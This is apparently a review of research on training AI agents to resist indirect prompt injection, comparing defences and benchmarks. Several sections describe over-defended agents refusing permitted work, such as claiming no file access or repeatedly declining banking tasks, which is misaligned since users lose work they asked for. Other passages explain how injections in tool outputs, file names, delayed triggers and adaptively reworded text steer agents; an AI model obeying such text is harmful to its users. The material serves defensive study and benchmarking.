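| Llama-3.1-8B | RETA | 45.4% | 36.3% / 1.76% | 49.2% / 3.75% |

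Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so each covers only 40 cases per model. He and colleagues deliberately made the set hard by choosing cases in which static attacks had already worked on the untrained model. Over six attacks, RETA's 2.92% attack success rate on Qwen amounts to 7 successes in 240 attempts, compared with 30 for Meta-SecAlign. That difference is real, but the counts on Llama, 9 and 12, are too close to rank the two methods.

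On Qwen, the agent's resistance made it fail more tasks. Its utility under adaptive attack was 13.4 points below Meta-SecAlign's and the lowest of any defence compared. When He and colleagues read through failed runs, they found that the model treated values from tool outputs as unusable even when the user's task depended on them. Training on a strict reading of RETA's second condition would teach this habit. The researchers suggest rewarding the agent for progress at each step, which would need finer checks than current benchmarks offer.

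Training on varied attacks may matter more than the reasoning. The hardest adaptive attack succeeded 50.0% of the time against a Qwen defender trained by reinforcement learning on static attacks. Training on the varied attacks lowered this to 17.5%, and adding both the reasoning and the three-part reward lowered it to 7.5%.

### Scoring each instruction separately

RETA's reward depends on how the whole task turned out. EDIC, the method in Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identify, Classify, Act*, scores what the model does with each instruction it finds. (These authors are not the Shi and colleagues who measured dependencies in tool-use datasets.)

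EDIC divides the text in outside data into three classes. A beneficial instruction is relevant to the user's request and safe. A harmful one is meant to override the request or cause unsafe behaviour. Contextual text gives information but no instructions. The code is beneficial and the stranger's comment is harmful. The notice about the profile picture is as hard to classify here as in AlignSentinel's three classes.

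The training data comes from emails, programming documentation, medical guidelines and encyclopaedia passages. Each document appears in three versions, with a beneficial instruction, a harmful one or both. Shi and colleagues then filter the examples by removing one instruction at a time. They drop an example if removing the harmful instruction changes the correct response, because the injection has altered the task. They also drop it if removing the beneficial instruction leaves the correct response unchanged, because the task never needed that instruction. This resembles the test of hiding an earlier step's output to see whether an agent can still finish.

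The model writes reasoning that finds each instruction, classifies it and acts on it. It first learns from examples by GPT-5.4, and then from the reward

$$R(y) = \sum_{k \in F} J(y, e_k) - \lambda \sum_{k \in X} J(y, e_k) + \alpha S(y)$$

$F$ is the set of instructions the model should follow, and $X$ is the set it should reject. $J(y, e_k)$ is 1 if a trained judge finds that response $y$ followed instruction $e_k$, and 0 if not. $S$ is the format score, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are weights. With $\lambda = 1$ and the format score left out, an agent that enters the code and ignores the comment scores 1, while an agent that obeys both or ignores both scores 0.

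Shi and colleagues measured following as well as rejecting:

| Model | Training | Harmful instructions rejected | Beneficial instructions followed | AgentDojo: utility / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 67.2% | 72.5% | 42.1% / 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | SecAlign | 81.8% | 56.9% | 43.5% / 3.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | ReasAlign | 83.5% | 77.6% | 44.2% / 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | EDIC | 91.2% | 89.5% | 46.8% / 0.4% |
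| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 74.9% | 85.5% | 6.6% / 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 91.9% | 68.1% | 6.2% / 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ReasAlign | 93.1% | 87.3% | 7.4% / 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | EDIC | 92.8% | 91.7% | 15.8% / 0.1% |

SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign lowered the models' scores for following useful instructions by 15.6 and 17.4 points, respectively. These drops are stronger evidence than selected examples that training a model only on instructions it should ignore can teach it to ignore useful ones too. EDIC's lead is less certain because the test examples come from the same pipeline as its training data. The AgentDojo results can't confirm that lead or rule it out, because the attacks rarely worked even on the untrained models.

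Shi and colleagues have come closest so far to the missing experiment on dependencies. They trained Qwen3-4B on three sets of 3,600 examples, filtered by how strongly the right response had to depend on the beneficial instruction. The model rejected 77.3% of harmful instructions with no such requirement, 82.8% with a looser one and 91.2% with the strictest. On AgentDojo, utility rose from 43.3% to 46.8%, and ASR fell from 1.1% to 0.4%. Training on examples in which the model needs one instruction may therefore also teach it to reject others. But the examples in the rejection test had apparently passed the strictest filter too, which favours the model trained on similar ones. The filter may also have removed badly made examples, which could also explain the improvement. In addition, the dependency lies within one document rather than across a chain of tool calls.

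It is less clear that both kinds of instruction have to appear in the same document. Combining them instead of using separate documents raised rejection of harmful instructions from 82.6% to 91.2% and compliance with beneficial ones from 84.2% to 89.5% on EDIC's own test, but made no real difference on AgentDojo. The model trained only on harmful instructions still followed 74.8% of beneficial ones, slightly more than the untrained model, so the figures don't support Shi and colleagues' claim that such training destroys compliance with beneficial instructions.

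Every harmful instruction in EDIC's data begins with a stock attack phrase, so a model trained on it could simply learn to reject those phrases. On 339 harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks, the Qwen model trained with EDIC responded properly 88.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% for SecAlign and 93.2% for the untrained model. This suggests the EDIC model hasn't simply learned to reject those words, but it doesn't show that the model would recognise a harmful instruction without them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may underestimate adaptive attackers.

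### The cost of writing it out

On AgentDojo's office tasks without attacks, RETA raised Qwen3-4B's average token use per task from 18,378 to 34,015, and the time from 4.4 seconds to 11.3. On banking tasks, the trained model used slightly fewer tokens than the untrained one but took twice as long. He and colleagues think the delay is acceptable when an agent's actions have outside consequences. That is more reasonable for a bank transfer than for looking up a date.

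The compute ReasAlign needs also grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates per step, so Li and colleagues recommend using few. Chang and colleagues suggest having the model reason only when a lightweight classifier flags an input as suspicious. This would save a lot of compute, but the model would not reason about attacks the classifier missed.

### When the action contradicts the reasoning

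A model can write a correct check and then act against it. In some of the failures that He and colleagues inspected, the RETA model wrote that the injected goal was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. They don't report how often this happened.

The three-part reward helps explain it. In the invented scores above, the agent that identifies the attack but forwards the mail anyway scores higher than the one that forwards it without checking, because the judge rewards reasoning that the agent doesn't act on. He and colleagues propose rewarding the agent at each step when its tool call matches the reasoning before it. EDIC avoids rewarding unused reasoning because its judge scores whether the response followed each instruction. It would still reward a right action taken for a bad reason, and that behavior might not carry over to a new attack.

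### Giving the model reasons to obey

The agent writes its check after reading the attacker's text, so the attacker can supply arguments for the agent to use in that check, such as the false conditions in the CausalArmor experiments.

He et al. reply that the attacker can't change the user's task, and that the agent must use that task to justify every tool call. But the agent also has to work out what the task requires, and attackers use false conditions to mislead it about this.

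Results so far are better than this worry suggests. In RETA's hardest adaptive test, the attacker could read the agent's full transcript after each attempt, presumably including its reasoning, and still succeeded in only 3 of 40 cases on Qwen and 2 of 40 on Llama. Chang and colleagues tested a static attack that places invented conversation before its instruction, on the same topic as the surrounding text. When the attack was in outside data, models trained with reasoning resisted it 87.7% of the time, compared with 15.1% for models trained without reasoning. When it was in the user's message, the figures were 70.3% and 21.8%.

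Some attacks described by He and colleagues present the attacker's goal as a necessary part of the task. The paper doesn't report separate results for these attacks, so it isn't known how often a false requirement tailored to the task gets past the check.

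## Whether trained agents still follow the instructions they need

He et al. found that their RETA model sometimes refused to use values its task depended on. Researchers call this kind of failure over-defence. The agent has learned to distrust instructions in tool outputs, so it also ignores the ones it needs. In the conference case, an over-defended agent submits the form, reads that the organisers have emailed a code, and stops. It may ask the user for the code, as one defended model did in Dhouib et al., although it could have looked the code up. It also ignores the stranger's comment, so its attack success rate is zero even though it hasn't finished the task.

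Some defences tell the agent to ignore all instructions in tool outputs. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, includes one that gives this reminder after every tool output. An agent that fully obeyed it could never register anyone on a site that sends verification codes.

A trained agent could stop following instructions it needs with little effect on its AgentDojo score. According to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan in response to what it reads. An agent that failed those six and performed as before on the rest would lose about six percentage points of benign utility.

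### Agents that fail at the first step

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) ran defence-trained models on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. They tested SecAlign and StruQ on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and Meta-SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B. StruQ is an earlier method that fine-tunes a model to separate instructions from data using special delimiters. The tasks contained no real attacks, but each tool output had a 30% chance of including a phrase that resembled one. The agent had ten steps and could try again after a refusal or an invalid tool call.

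| Model | Training | Refused at step 1 | Invalid output at step 1 | Finished within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
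| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

At the first step, the agent has read only the system prompt and the user's request, so it has no tool output to distrust. In one example, a user asks for a report in her documents folder, and Llama with SecAlign replies that it can't access files, although it has the tools to do so. This failure is worse than over-defence, and the same agent might refuse even to submit the conference form.

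Other failures come later in a task, as when Mistral with SecAlign checks a user's bank balance, then repeats nine times that it can't proceed with financial transactions. The trained models also refuse harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. On 61 technical passages chosen for such words, Llama with SecAlign refused 1 of 30 on general topics but 14 of 31 on security. Llama with StruQ refused about 70% of both kinds, and without either kind of training it refused none.

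Li and Zhao overstate some of their conclusions. They describe early failures as unrecoverable, but Llama with StruQ failed at the first step in 77% of tasks and still finished 80%. They also report that the training made models easier to attack, but they chose 160 of their 289 attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied, which makes that result hard to avoid.

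The completion rates also look too high. Finished and timed-out runs add up to 100% for every model, so there is no separate category for tasks that an agent finished incorrectly. "Finished" therefore seems to mean only that the agent said it was done. Wang and colleagues measured a benign utility of 23.7% for Llama-3.1-8B with Meta-SecAlign, compared with the 85.6% here.

SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign both use DPO, but only SecAlign's models refused at the first step, so the training objective alone can't explain the refusals. The choice of model doesn't explain them either, since SecAlign produced almost the same refusal rate on Llama and Mistral. The model may explain how well the agent recovers, because the number of tasks completed fell far more with Mistral than with Llama.

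The most likely cause is the kind of response that the training data rewarded. In Li and Zhao's example of a SecAlign training pair, the user asks for the contents of a file that includes an injection. The preferred response declines to carry out the injection but also doesn't list the contents. If many of the 30,000 pairs look like this, the model has learned to refuse. Chen and colleagues fixed a similar collapse by changing only the training examples while still using DPO, which also suggests that the data is the cause.

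StruQ's invalid outputs are harder to explain. Li and Zhao doubt that formatting caused them, because they removed the delimiters before reading the tool calls and checked failures by hand, but they don't say how many failures they checked. Meta-SecAlign finished about one task fewer than the baseline, which was the older Llama-3-8B rather than the model Meta-SecAlign was trained from. The results therefore support the paper's subtitle, *Defense Training Breaks LLM Agents*, better for two older recipes on small models than for defence training in general.

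### Tasks that need an outsider's instruction

AgentDyn tests over-defence more directly. Its 60 tasks are split equally between shopping, GitHub and daily life, and each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds along the way. Several resemble the conference registration. In one, a bank holds any transfer above $500 until the agent enters a one-time code from the user's inbox. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

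The benchmark pairs these tasks with 28 attacker goals to make 560 injection cases. The injected text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an advertisement on a web page. The main experiments use a standard static attack. Nine of the ten defences are added to an existing model, GPT-4o.

| Defence | What it does | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
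| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool outputs as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Discards tool outputs it flags | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Detects injections | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the tools in advance | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
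| CaMeL | Writes a fixed program in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | Restricts tools with a policy that it updates | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans in advance and checks departures | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

Every defence that kept benign utility above 30% left an attack success rate of at least 27%. The others stopped most attacks but also prevented the agent from doing most of its work. PIGuard and ProtectAI misclassified helpful instructions as attacks. Tool Filter often removes a tool that the agent later needs. CaMeL can't respond to a request for a code if its program wasn't written to handle one.

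The tenth defence, Meta-SecAlign, is the only one that trains the agent. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's benign utility from 10.0% to 55.0% and lowered its attack success rate from 11.9% to 9.0%. *AgentDyn* calls it a much more viable candidate for real use than the other defences.

This counts against the argument that training needs dependent tasks, because Meta-SecAlign's data contains none. But the untrained Llama solved only 6 of the 60 tasks, and as on AgentDojo, the training may mainly have fixed its trouble with tool calls. When a model fails almost every task before training, we can't tell whether training taught it to ignore helpful instructions. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model solved only 3 tasks, and the benchmark has no result for its untrained version.

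Some newer models did well without an added defence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a benign utility of 71.7% and an ASR of 0.9%, and GPT-5-mini had 65.0% and 0.4%. *AgentDyn* suggests that these models were probably trained on common attack templates, so the low ASRs may not carry over to other attacks. Still, the results show that a model can resist a familiar attack without becoming over-defended. Adding PIGuard to Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its benign utility to 13.3%.

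### A cue beside a distractor

A low score on AgentDyn could mean that the agent distrusts helpful instructions or that it can't do the task. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, separate these two explanations with the Task Alignment Benchmark (TAB). They started with 89 command-line tasks and shortened each request until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer complete it. They put the missing information, called the cue, in a file or command output that the agent was likely to read. They placed a distractor, a plausible instruction that the task doesn't need, next to the cue. Six tasks could still be solved without the cue. Mavali and colleagues say they excluded these six, but the number of runs behind their scores is consistent with all 89 tasks.

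In one task, a user asks for records missing from a database. According to the cue, a log file is damaged and the database should have 11 records. The distractor is an instruction to save the system's kernel version to a file. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all used the cue, but only Claude ignored the distractor. Claude's stated reason was that the distractor didn't come from the user. The cue didn't come from the user either, so that can't have been its only reason.

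TAB measures how well an agent uses cues ($U$) and resists distractors ($R$):

$$U = \Pr(\text{solves the task} \mid \text{can solve it from the full request, and saw the cue})$$

$$R = 1 - \Pr(\text{carries out the distractor} \mid \text{saw the distractor})$$

The overall score is $T = U \times R$. An agent that ignores every instruction it finds gets $U = 0$, and one that follows every instruction gets $R = 0$, so both have $T = 0$.

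In an average pass through the benchmark, GPT-5.5 saw the cue in about 58 tasks that it could solve from the full request. It solved about 49 of these, so $U \approx 0.85$. It saw about 78 distractors and carried out about 57 of them, so $R \approx 0.27$. Its overall score is $0.85 \times 0.27 \approx 0.23$.

The last column below gives the share of individual runs in which the agent both solved the task and left the distractor alone.

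| Agent | Original tasks solved | $U$ | $R$ | $T$ | Both right in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% | 72% |
| GLM-5 | 53% | 66% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45% | 63% | 24% | 15% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 64% | 28% | 18% | 10% |
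| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 57% | 34% | 20% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 61% | 45% | 28% | 17% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% | 29% |

These agents have the opposite problem to over-defence. They usually use the cue, but all except Claude also carry out about half of the distractors or more. Most scores are lower when an agent has to use the cue and ignore the distractor in the same run. This may be because agents tend to obey the distractor in the same runs where they use the cue, but it may also be because $U$ and $R$ cover different sets of tasks.

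The distractors are misaligned in the same way as the notice about the profile picture, though they are harmless and some users might not mind an extra file. Agents followed them more often when they looked relevant. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched the surrounding files, and 50% of those that matched the task itself. Putting a cue next to a distractor made MiniMax and Qwen 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to follow it.

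The injections in RAISED's training data probably resemble the middle group more than the hardest one, because the injection writer has no access to the user's request.

Mavali and colleagues then added six defences to three of the agents. Each cell below gives $U$ / $R$ / $T$ in percent.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 mini | MiniMax-M2.7 | Qwen-3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 / 24 / 15 | 66 / 51 / 33 | 73 / 52 / 37 |
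| SIC (sanitises tool outputs) | 0 / 94 / 0 | 18 / 88 / 16 | 5 / 95 / 4 |
| PromptArmor (detects and removes injections) | 56 / 48 / 27 | 49 / 71 / 35 | 43 / 62 / 27 |
| Spotlighting | 56 / 67 / 37 | 60 / 67 / 41 | 49 / 72 / 36 |
| RUP (repeats the user's request) | 64 / 80 / 51 | 55 / 75 / 42 | 48 / 78 / 37 |
| Firewall (filters tool outputs) | 41 / 78 / 32 | 11 / 53 / 6 | 0 / 50 / 0 |
| Task Shield | 58 / 91 / 53 | 11 / 43 / 4 | 0 / 47 / 0 |

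SIC is the clearest case of over-defence, because it stops nearly all distractors but removes the cues too. Mavali and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly fail to improve task alignment, but five of the six defences raised $T$ for GPT-5.4 mini, and repeating the request more than tripled it without lowering $U$. These figures come from a single run per defence, though, and no defence improved Qwen's score.

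Firewall and Task Shield scored very low on MiniMax and Qwen for a different reason. With these defences, the agents rarely got far enough to choose between the cue and the distractor. They saw the distractor in only 6% to 7% of runs, compared with about 84% without the defences. The scores therefore reflect a breakdown of the whole system and are based on only a few relevant runs.

### What the tests imply for training data

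TAB tests no defence that trains the agent, and AgentDyn tests only one, on a model that scored very low before the training. The two benchmarks therefore show that blanket distrust hurts agents' performance, but not that training without dependent tasks causes this distrust.

Dhouib and colleagues' own runs on AgentDyn provide better evidence, because two of their three models could already do most of the tasks. After training with Meta-SecAlign's recipe, Gemma completed about 10 fewer of the 60 tasks, while Qwen completed about 2 more. Training on data without dependent tasks can therefore cause serious over-defence, but doesn't always.

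Changes to training other than adding dependent tasks can also help. On Gemma, RAISED kept most of its advantage over Meta-SecAlign's recipe without the requested structures, so much of it must come from the training objective, the use of real tool calls or the model's practice on its own tasks.

A better test would use TAB to compare agents trained with dependent tasks and agents trained without them. Each agent would first attempt the full requests, so that a loss of general ability wouldn't be mistaken for distrust of the cue. Mavali and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could teach agents to be selective in this way, but they haven't tried it.

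### Actions that can't be undone

Defenders of a cautious agent can reply that some lost tasks are a fair price where mistakes are irreversible. Suppose stopping unnecessarily costs the user $C$, obeying an attack costs her $L$, and an instruction has probability $p$ of being an attack. Stopping is then cheaper on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

If stopping costs her $3 worth of time and a fraudulent transfer would cost $2,000, the agent should stop whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.15%. If the mistake would cost $1, it should stop only when that chance exceeds 75%.

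AgentDyn's tasks give this reply some support. Agents often paused to ask for confirmation, for instance before requesting a one-time code, so the benchmark includes an instruction to finish without asking. But a bank may send a code for large transfers so that a person has to approve them. In another task, a failed update to a code repository returns a message with two options, one of which overwrites the existing version. A user might well prefer an agent that asked first.

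But the reply doesn't justify most of the failures in these tests. Listing files or searching an inbox changes nothing, so an agent that refuses to do either fails the task without preventing any irreversible harm. When an action is risky, the agent should ask the user first rather than abandon the task or claim to have finished it.

Limiting caution to risky actions may disrupt few ordinary tasks. *LivePI* (2026) tested a two-layer guard on 123 ordinary tasks for an agent called OpenClaw. The guard reviewed 8 of 899 tool calls and blocked one, so blocking could have ruined at most one task.

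## Whether the training holds against new attacks

A trained agent may ignore the stranger's comment because the comment doesn't serve the registration, or only because it resembles the injections in the training data. The agent behaves the same way in both cases until it meets an unfamiliar attack. An attack can be new in at least six ways, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to withstand.

| What is new | Example, for an agent trained on the original conference page |
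|---|---|
| Wording | The comment asks for the same mail in the style of a routine notice |
| User task | The user wants to cancel her registration |
| Tools and domain | The agent is managing a bank account |
| Place | The instruction is in the name of an attached file |
| Timing | The comment asks for the mail only once the user has thanked the agent |
| Adaptive attacker | The stranger sees that his comment failed and keeps rewriting it |

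One test can cover several of these steps. Their order is approximate, since some models perform fairly well against an adaptive attacker but badly when the timing changes.

Most of the results so far concern the first three steps. For example, the protection from Meta-SecAlign and RAISED carried over from their training data to AgentDojo's tools and tasks. This tested the protection on different tasks and domains, but only against static attacks.

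### New places for the injection

AgentDojo mostly hides injections in text that people write for other people, such as emails and reviews. *INFUSE* tests agents that work through the command line, and hides instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying an application, and 56 attacks, such as sending a private key to an outside server. The agent can run any command, so attacks rarely fail because it lacks a tool.

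Across 19 models without a defence, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average according to a language model judge, and 15.4% according to programs that checked for concrete damage. The judge's figure may be too low, because the judge tended to miss compromised runs that human reviewers caught.

Stronger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but the attack succeeded in 26.3%. It often treated an injected instruction as something the task required and carried it out. The CausalArmor experiments tested this kind of false dependency on purpose, but here it appeared without an attacker tailoring the claim to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but only because a cost limit cut many of its runs short.

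The main comparison tests five defences that don't change the agent's weights, using a subset of attacks that often succeeded. Explicit warnings against injections reduced the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while two filters designed for chat safety reduced it only to about 44%. These results show that filters can fail in settings they weren't designed for, but the comparison doesn't test whether training has the same problem.

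The evidence on trained models covers milder changes in where an attack appears. OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy tests a model trained on attacks in search results against attacks in other tool outputs, and IH-Challenge tests a model trained on attacks in user messages against attacks in tool outputs. Neither tests attacks in places as unusual as a file name or an error message.

Whether an attack works also depends on the software around the model, and a success rate from one set-up is a weak guide to another. *INFUSE* took 456 attacks that had succeeded in other software and replayed them in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model, task and attack. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some would presumably have failed on a second attempt in the original software too, so the change of software may explain only part of the drop.

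### Instructions that take effect later

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied injections whose instructions apply only once a condition is met, such as the user ending the conversation. They wrote 896 attacks in two versions, one immediate and one delayed, with the same goal and surrounding document. The agent first did an ordinary AgentDojo task that led it to read the injection. The user then sent a harmless message that met the condition. Both versions ran for both turns, so the delayed attack had no extra chance to work.

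| Model, no added defence | Immediate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Grok never carried out the immediate injections but carried out about a third of the delayed ones. Unlike the other models, the small Llama model often acted as soon as it read the injection, whatever the condition. The two Qwen models resisted both versions.

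Szczepaniak and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on 2,002 pairs of attacks. This test provides the best evidence so far on whether the training carries over to delayed instructions.

| Model | Immediate | Delayed, acted on at once | Delayed, acted on later | Delayed, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 18.7% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 27.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

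The training stopped every immediate attack and more than halved the success rate of delayed ones. But most of the improvement on delayed attacks comes from cases in which the untrained model acted too early. At the later turn, the success rate fell by less than a third, from 17.1% to 11.8%.

Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute this to the instruction's position. When the condition is met, the newest message comes from the user, and the injected text is part of the conversation history, which the model treats as trusted. This explanation seems incomplete, because the text is presumably still between the markers that Meta-SecAlign trained the model to treat as untrusted.

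Another possible reason is that Meta-SecAlign's training always gives the model a trusted instruction to answer instead of the injected one, while a user who only says thank you gives it no such instruction. This would fit the results for the undefended models, most of which were most vulnerable to delayed attacks when the condition was a polite closing. On Grok, for example, these attacks worked 59.6% of the time, compared with 19.3% when the condition was a request for some action. Nobody has tested this explanation on the trained model.

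Adding examples of the new attack to the training data helped only a little. Szczepaniak and colleagues trained Meta-SecAlign further on 1,200 preference pairs in which the preferred response ignores the delayed instruction. They kept some of the closing phrases out of the training data to test whether the training would generalize to them. The attack's success rate fell from 11.8% to 9.6% after 50 training steps, then rose to 10.4% by the end of training at step 150. That is 45 fewer successes in 2,002 cases at step 50 and 28 fewer at step 150. The 9.6% figure slightly overstates the improvement, because it comes from whichever of three versions did best on the test itself. The set of 1,200 pairs is small compared with Meta-SecAlign's original training set, but the rise after step 50 gives little reason to expect much from training for longer.

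Separate detectors did better against delayed attacks once their training data included such attacks. PromptGuard 2 and PIGuard cut the success rate from 34.3% to 7.5% and 8.1%, on a slightly different set of runs. They were worse than Meta-SecAlign on immediate attacks, 12.9% and 8.0% of which still succeeded, compared with none against Meta-SecAlign. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore suggest combining a detector with Meta-SecAlign. They also warn that the retrained detectors faced attacks much like those in their training data, and the results don't measure how many ordinary tasks the detectors would disrupt.

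Their own detector, DeFuse, illustrates the second problem. It scores overlapping stretches of 15 words and flags a document if any stretch looks suspicious. If each of $N$ stretches has a chance $p$ of a false alarm, and the chances are independent, the chance of a false alarm for the document is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each stretch of text has a false alarm probability of $p = 0.01$, a document of about 2,000 words, which contains 402 stretches, has a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold for longer documents reduces the false alarms.

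Aligned instructions are often conditional too, so a detector that looks for conditional phrasing could remove guidance that dependent tasks need. For example, the organisers' email might tell the user to enter the code when it arrives and to request another if it has expired.

Dependent tasks might help an agent resist delayed attacks, because an agent working through many steps keeps an injection in its context long after reading it. In RAISED, the student must match the clean prediction at every later step, which gives it practice at ignoring injections it read earlier. But the tasks usually start from one request and end when the agent finishes, so they offer little practice with conversations that continue afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested RAISED against delayed attacks.

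The experiments were limited to two-turn conversations. A longer conversation might push the injection out of the model's context or bury it under other topics.

### Attackers who adapt

Suppose an attacker has ten ways of wording the same instruction. Nine never work, and one works 40% of the time. If a static test picks a wording at random, the average success rate will be 4%. An attacker who can see the results will settle on the wording that works and succeed 40% of the time.

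He and colleagues measured this gap for seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B before introducing RETA. For each defence, they took the most successful static attack and the most successful of six adaptive ones. The average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rise was 11.5 percentage points. The defences that did best against static attacks, including Meta-SecAlign, had adaptive attack success rates of up to 50.0%.

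Part of the rise comes from the test design. The static attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered 40, chosen because the untrained model was vulnerable in them. Even an unchanged attack would probably succeed more often on those 40. Taking the highest of six results also raises the reported rate through chance. If six attacks each had a true success rate of 40% and were each tested on 40 cases, with chance affecting each result independently, the highest measured rate would average about 50%.

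The comparison shows that static tests overstate robustness, but 20 points is an unreliable estimate of how much. The comparison also provides little evidence about training, because Meta-SecAlign is the only one of the seven that trains the agent.

He and colleagues took the settings for one of their attacks from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which argued that defences against jailbreaks and injections should be tested by attackers who know how the defences work. According to *AutoDojo*, attackers with that knowledge and ample resources beat most defences based on prompting or filtering more than 90% of the time. Human experts helped with some of those attacks, so the result shows what is possible rather than what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

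In earlier research on image recognition, many defences that had held against fixed attacks failed once attackers adapted to them. A later study broke thirteen defences that their developers had already tested against adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack may therefore fail only because the attacker was weak.

*AutoDojo* tests a weaker attacker, who sees only how often each injection works and doesn't know which defence is present or exactly what the user asked for. The attacker's goals and the places he can write to are the same as in AgentDojo, so the test covers adaptation and new wording together, but not the other steps.

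On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier adaptive attack given the same number of attempts. AgentDojo's standard static attack succeeded more often than both, at 58.6%. A direct instruction is hard to improve on when the model has no defence, so adapting the attack helps only when there is one.

None of the ten defences in the comparison trains the agent, but four train a separate model to screen tool outputs. All figures in the table are for GPT-4o-mini.

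| Defence | Trained part | Benign utility | ASR, static | ASR, *AutoDojo* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | None | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | None | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
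| Progent | None | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | None | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | None | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | None | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard blocks all of the static attacks but lets through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks get past it by making the injected text look like ordinary data, such as payment details on a bill. A real attacker could use whichever version works better, so the higher success rate is the better estimate of the risk.

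The defences that held up restrict what the agent may do, whatever the text looks like. ROPE, for example, blocks a tool call if a sensitive argument, such as an account number, came from untrusted content. An agent restricted this way can still follow outside guidance. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini had a benign utility of 43.3% with ROPE and 46.7% without it, and adaptive attacks against it with ROPE succeeded 2.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more benign utility, falling from 36.7% to 25.0% with ROPE.

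*AutoDojo* also groups AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request gave every detail, 31.1% when the agent had to look up something such as an amount, and 54.2% when what the agent should do depended on outside text. The last figure comes from only 24 cases across four user tasks, and the pattern did not appear in one of AgentDyn's three settings. Still, dependent tasks mostly belong to the second and third groups, because the user leaves some steps for the agent to discover. A test of mostly fully specified requests would therefore overstate an agent's safety on the conference registration task.

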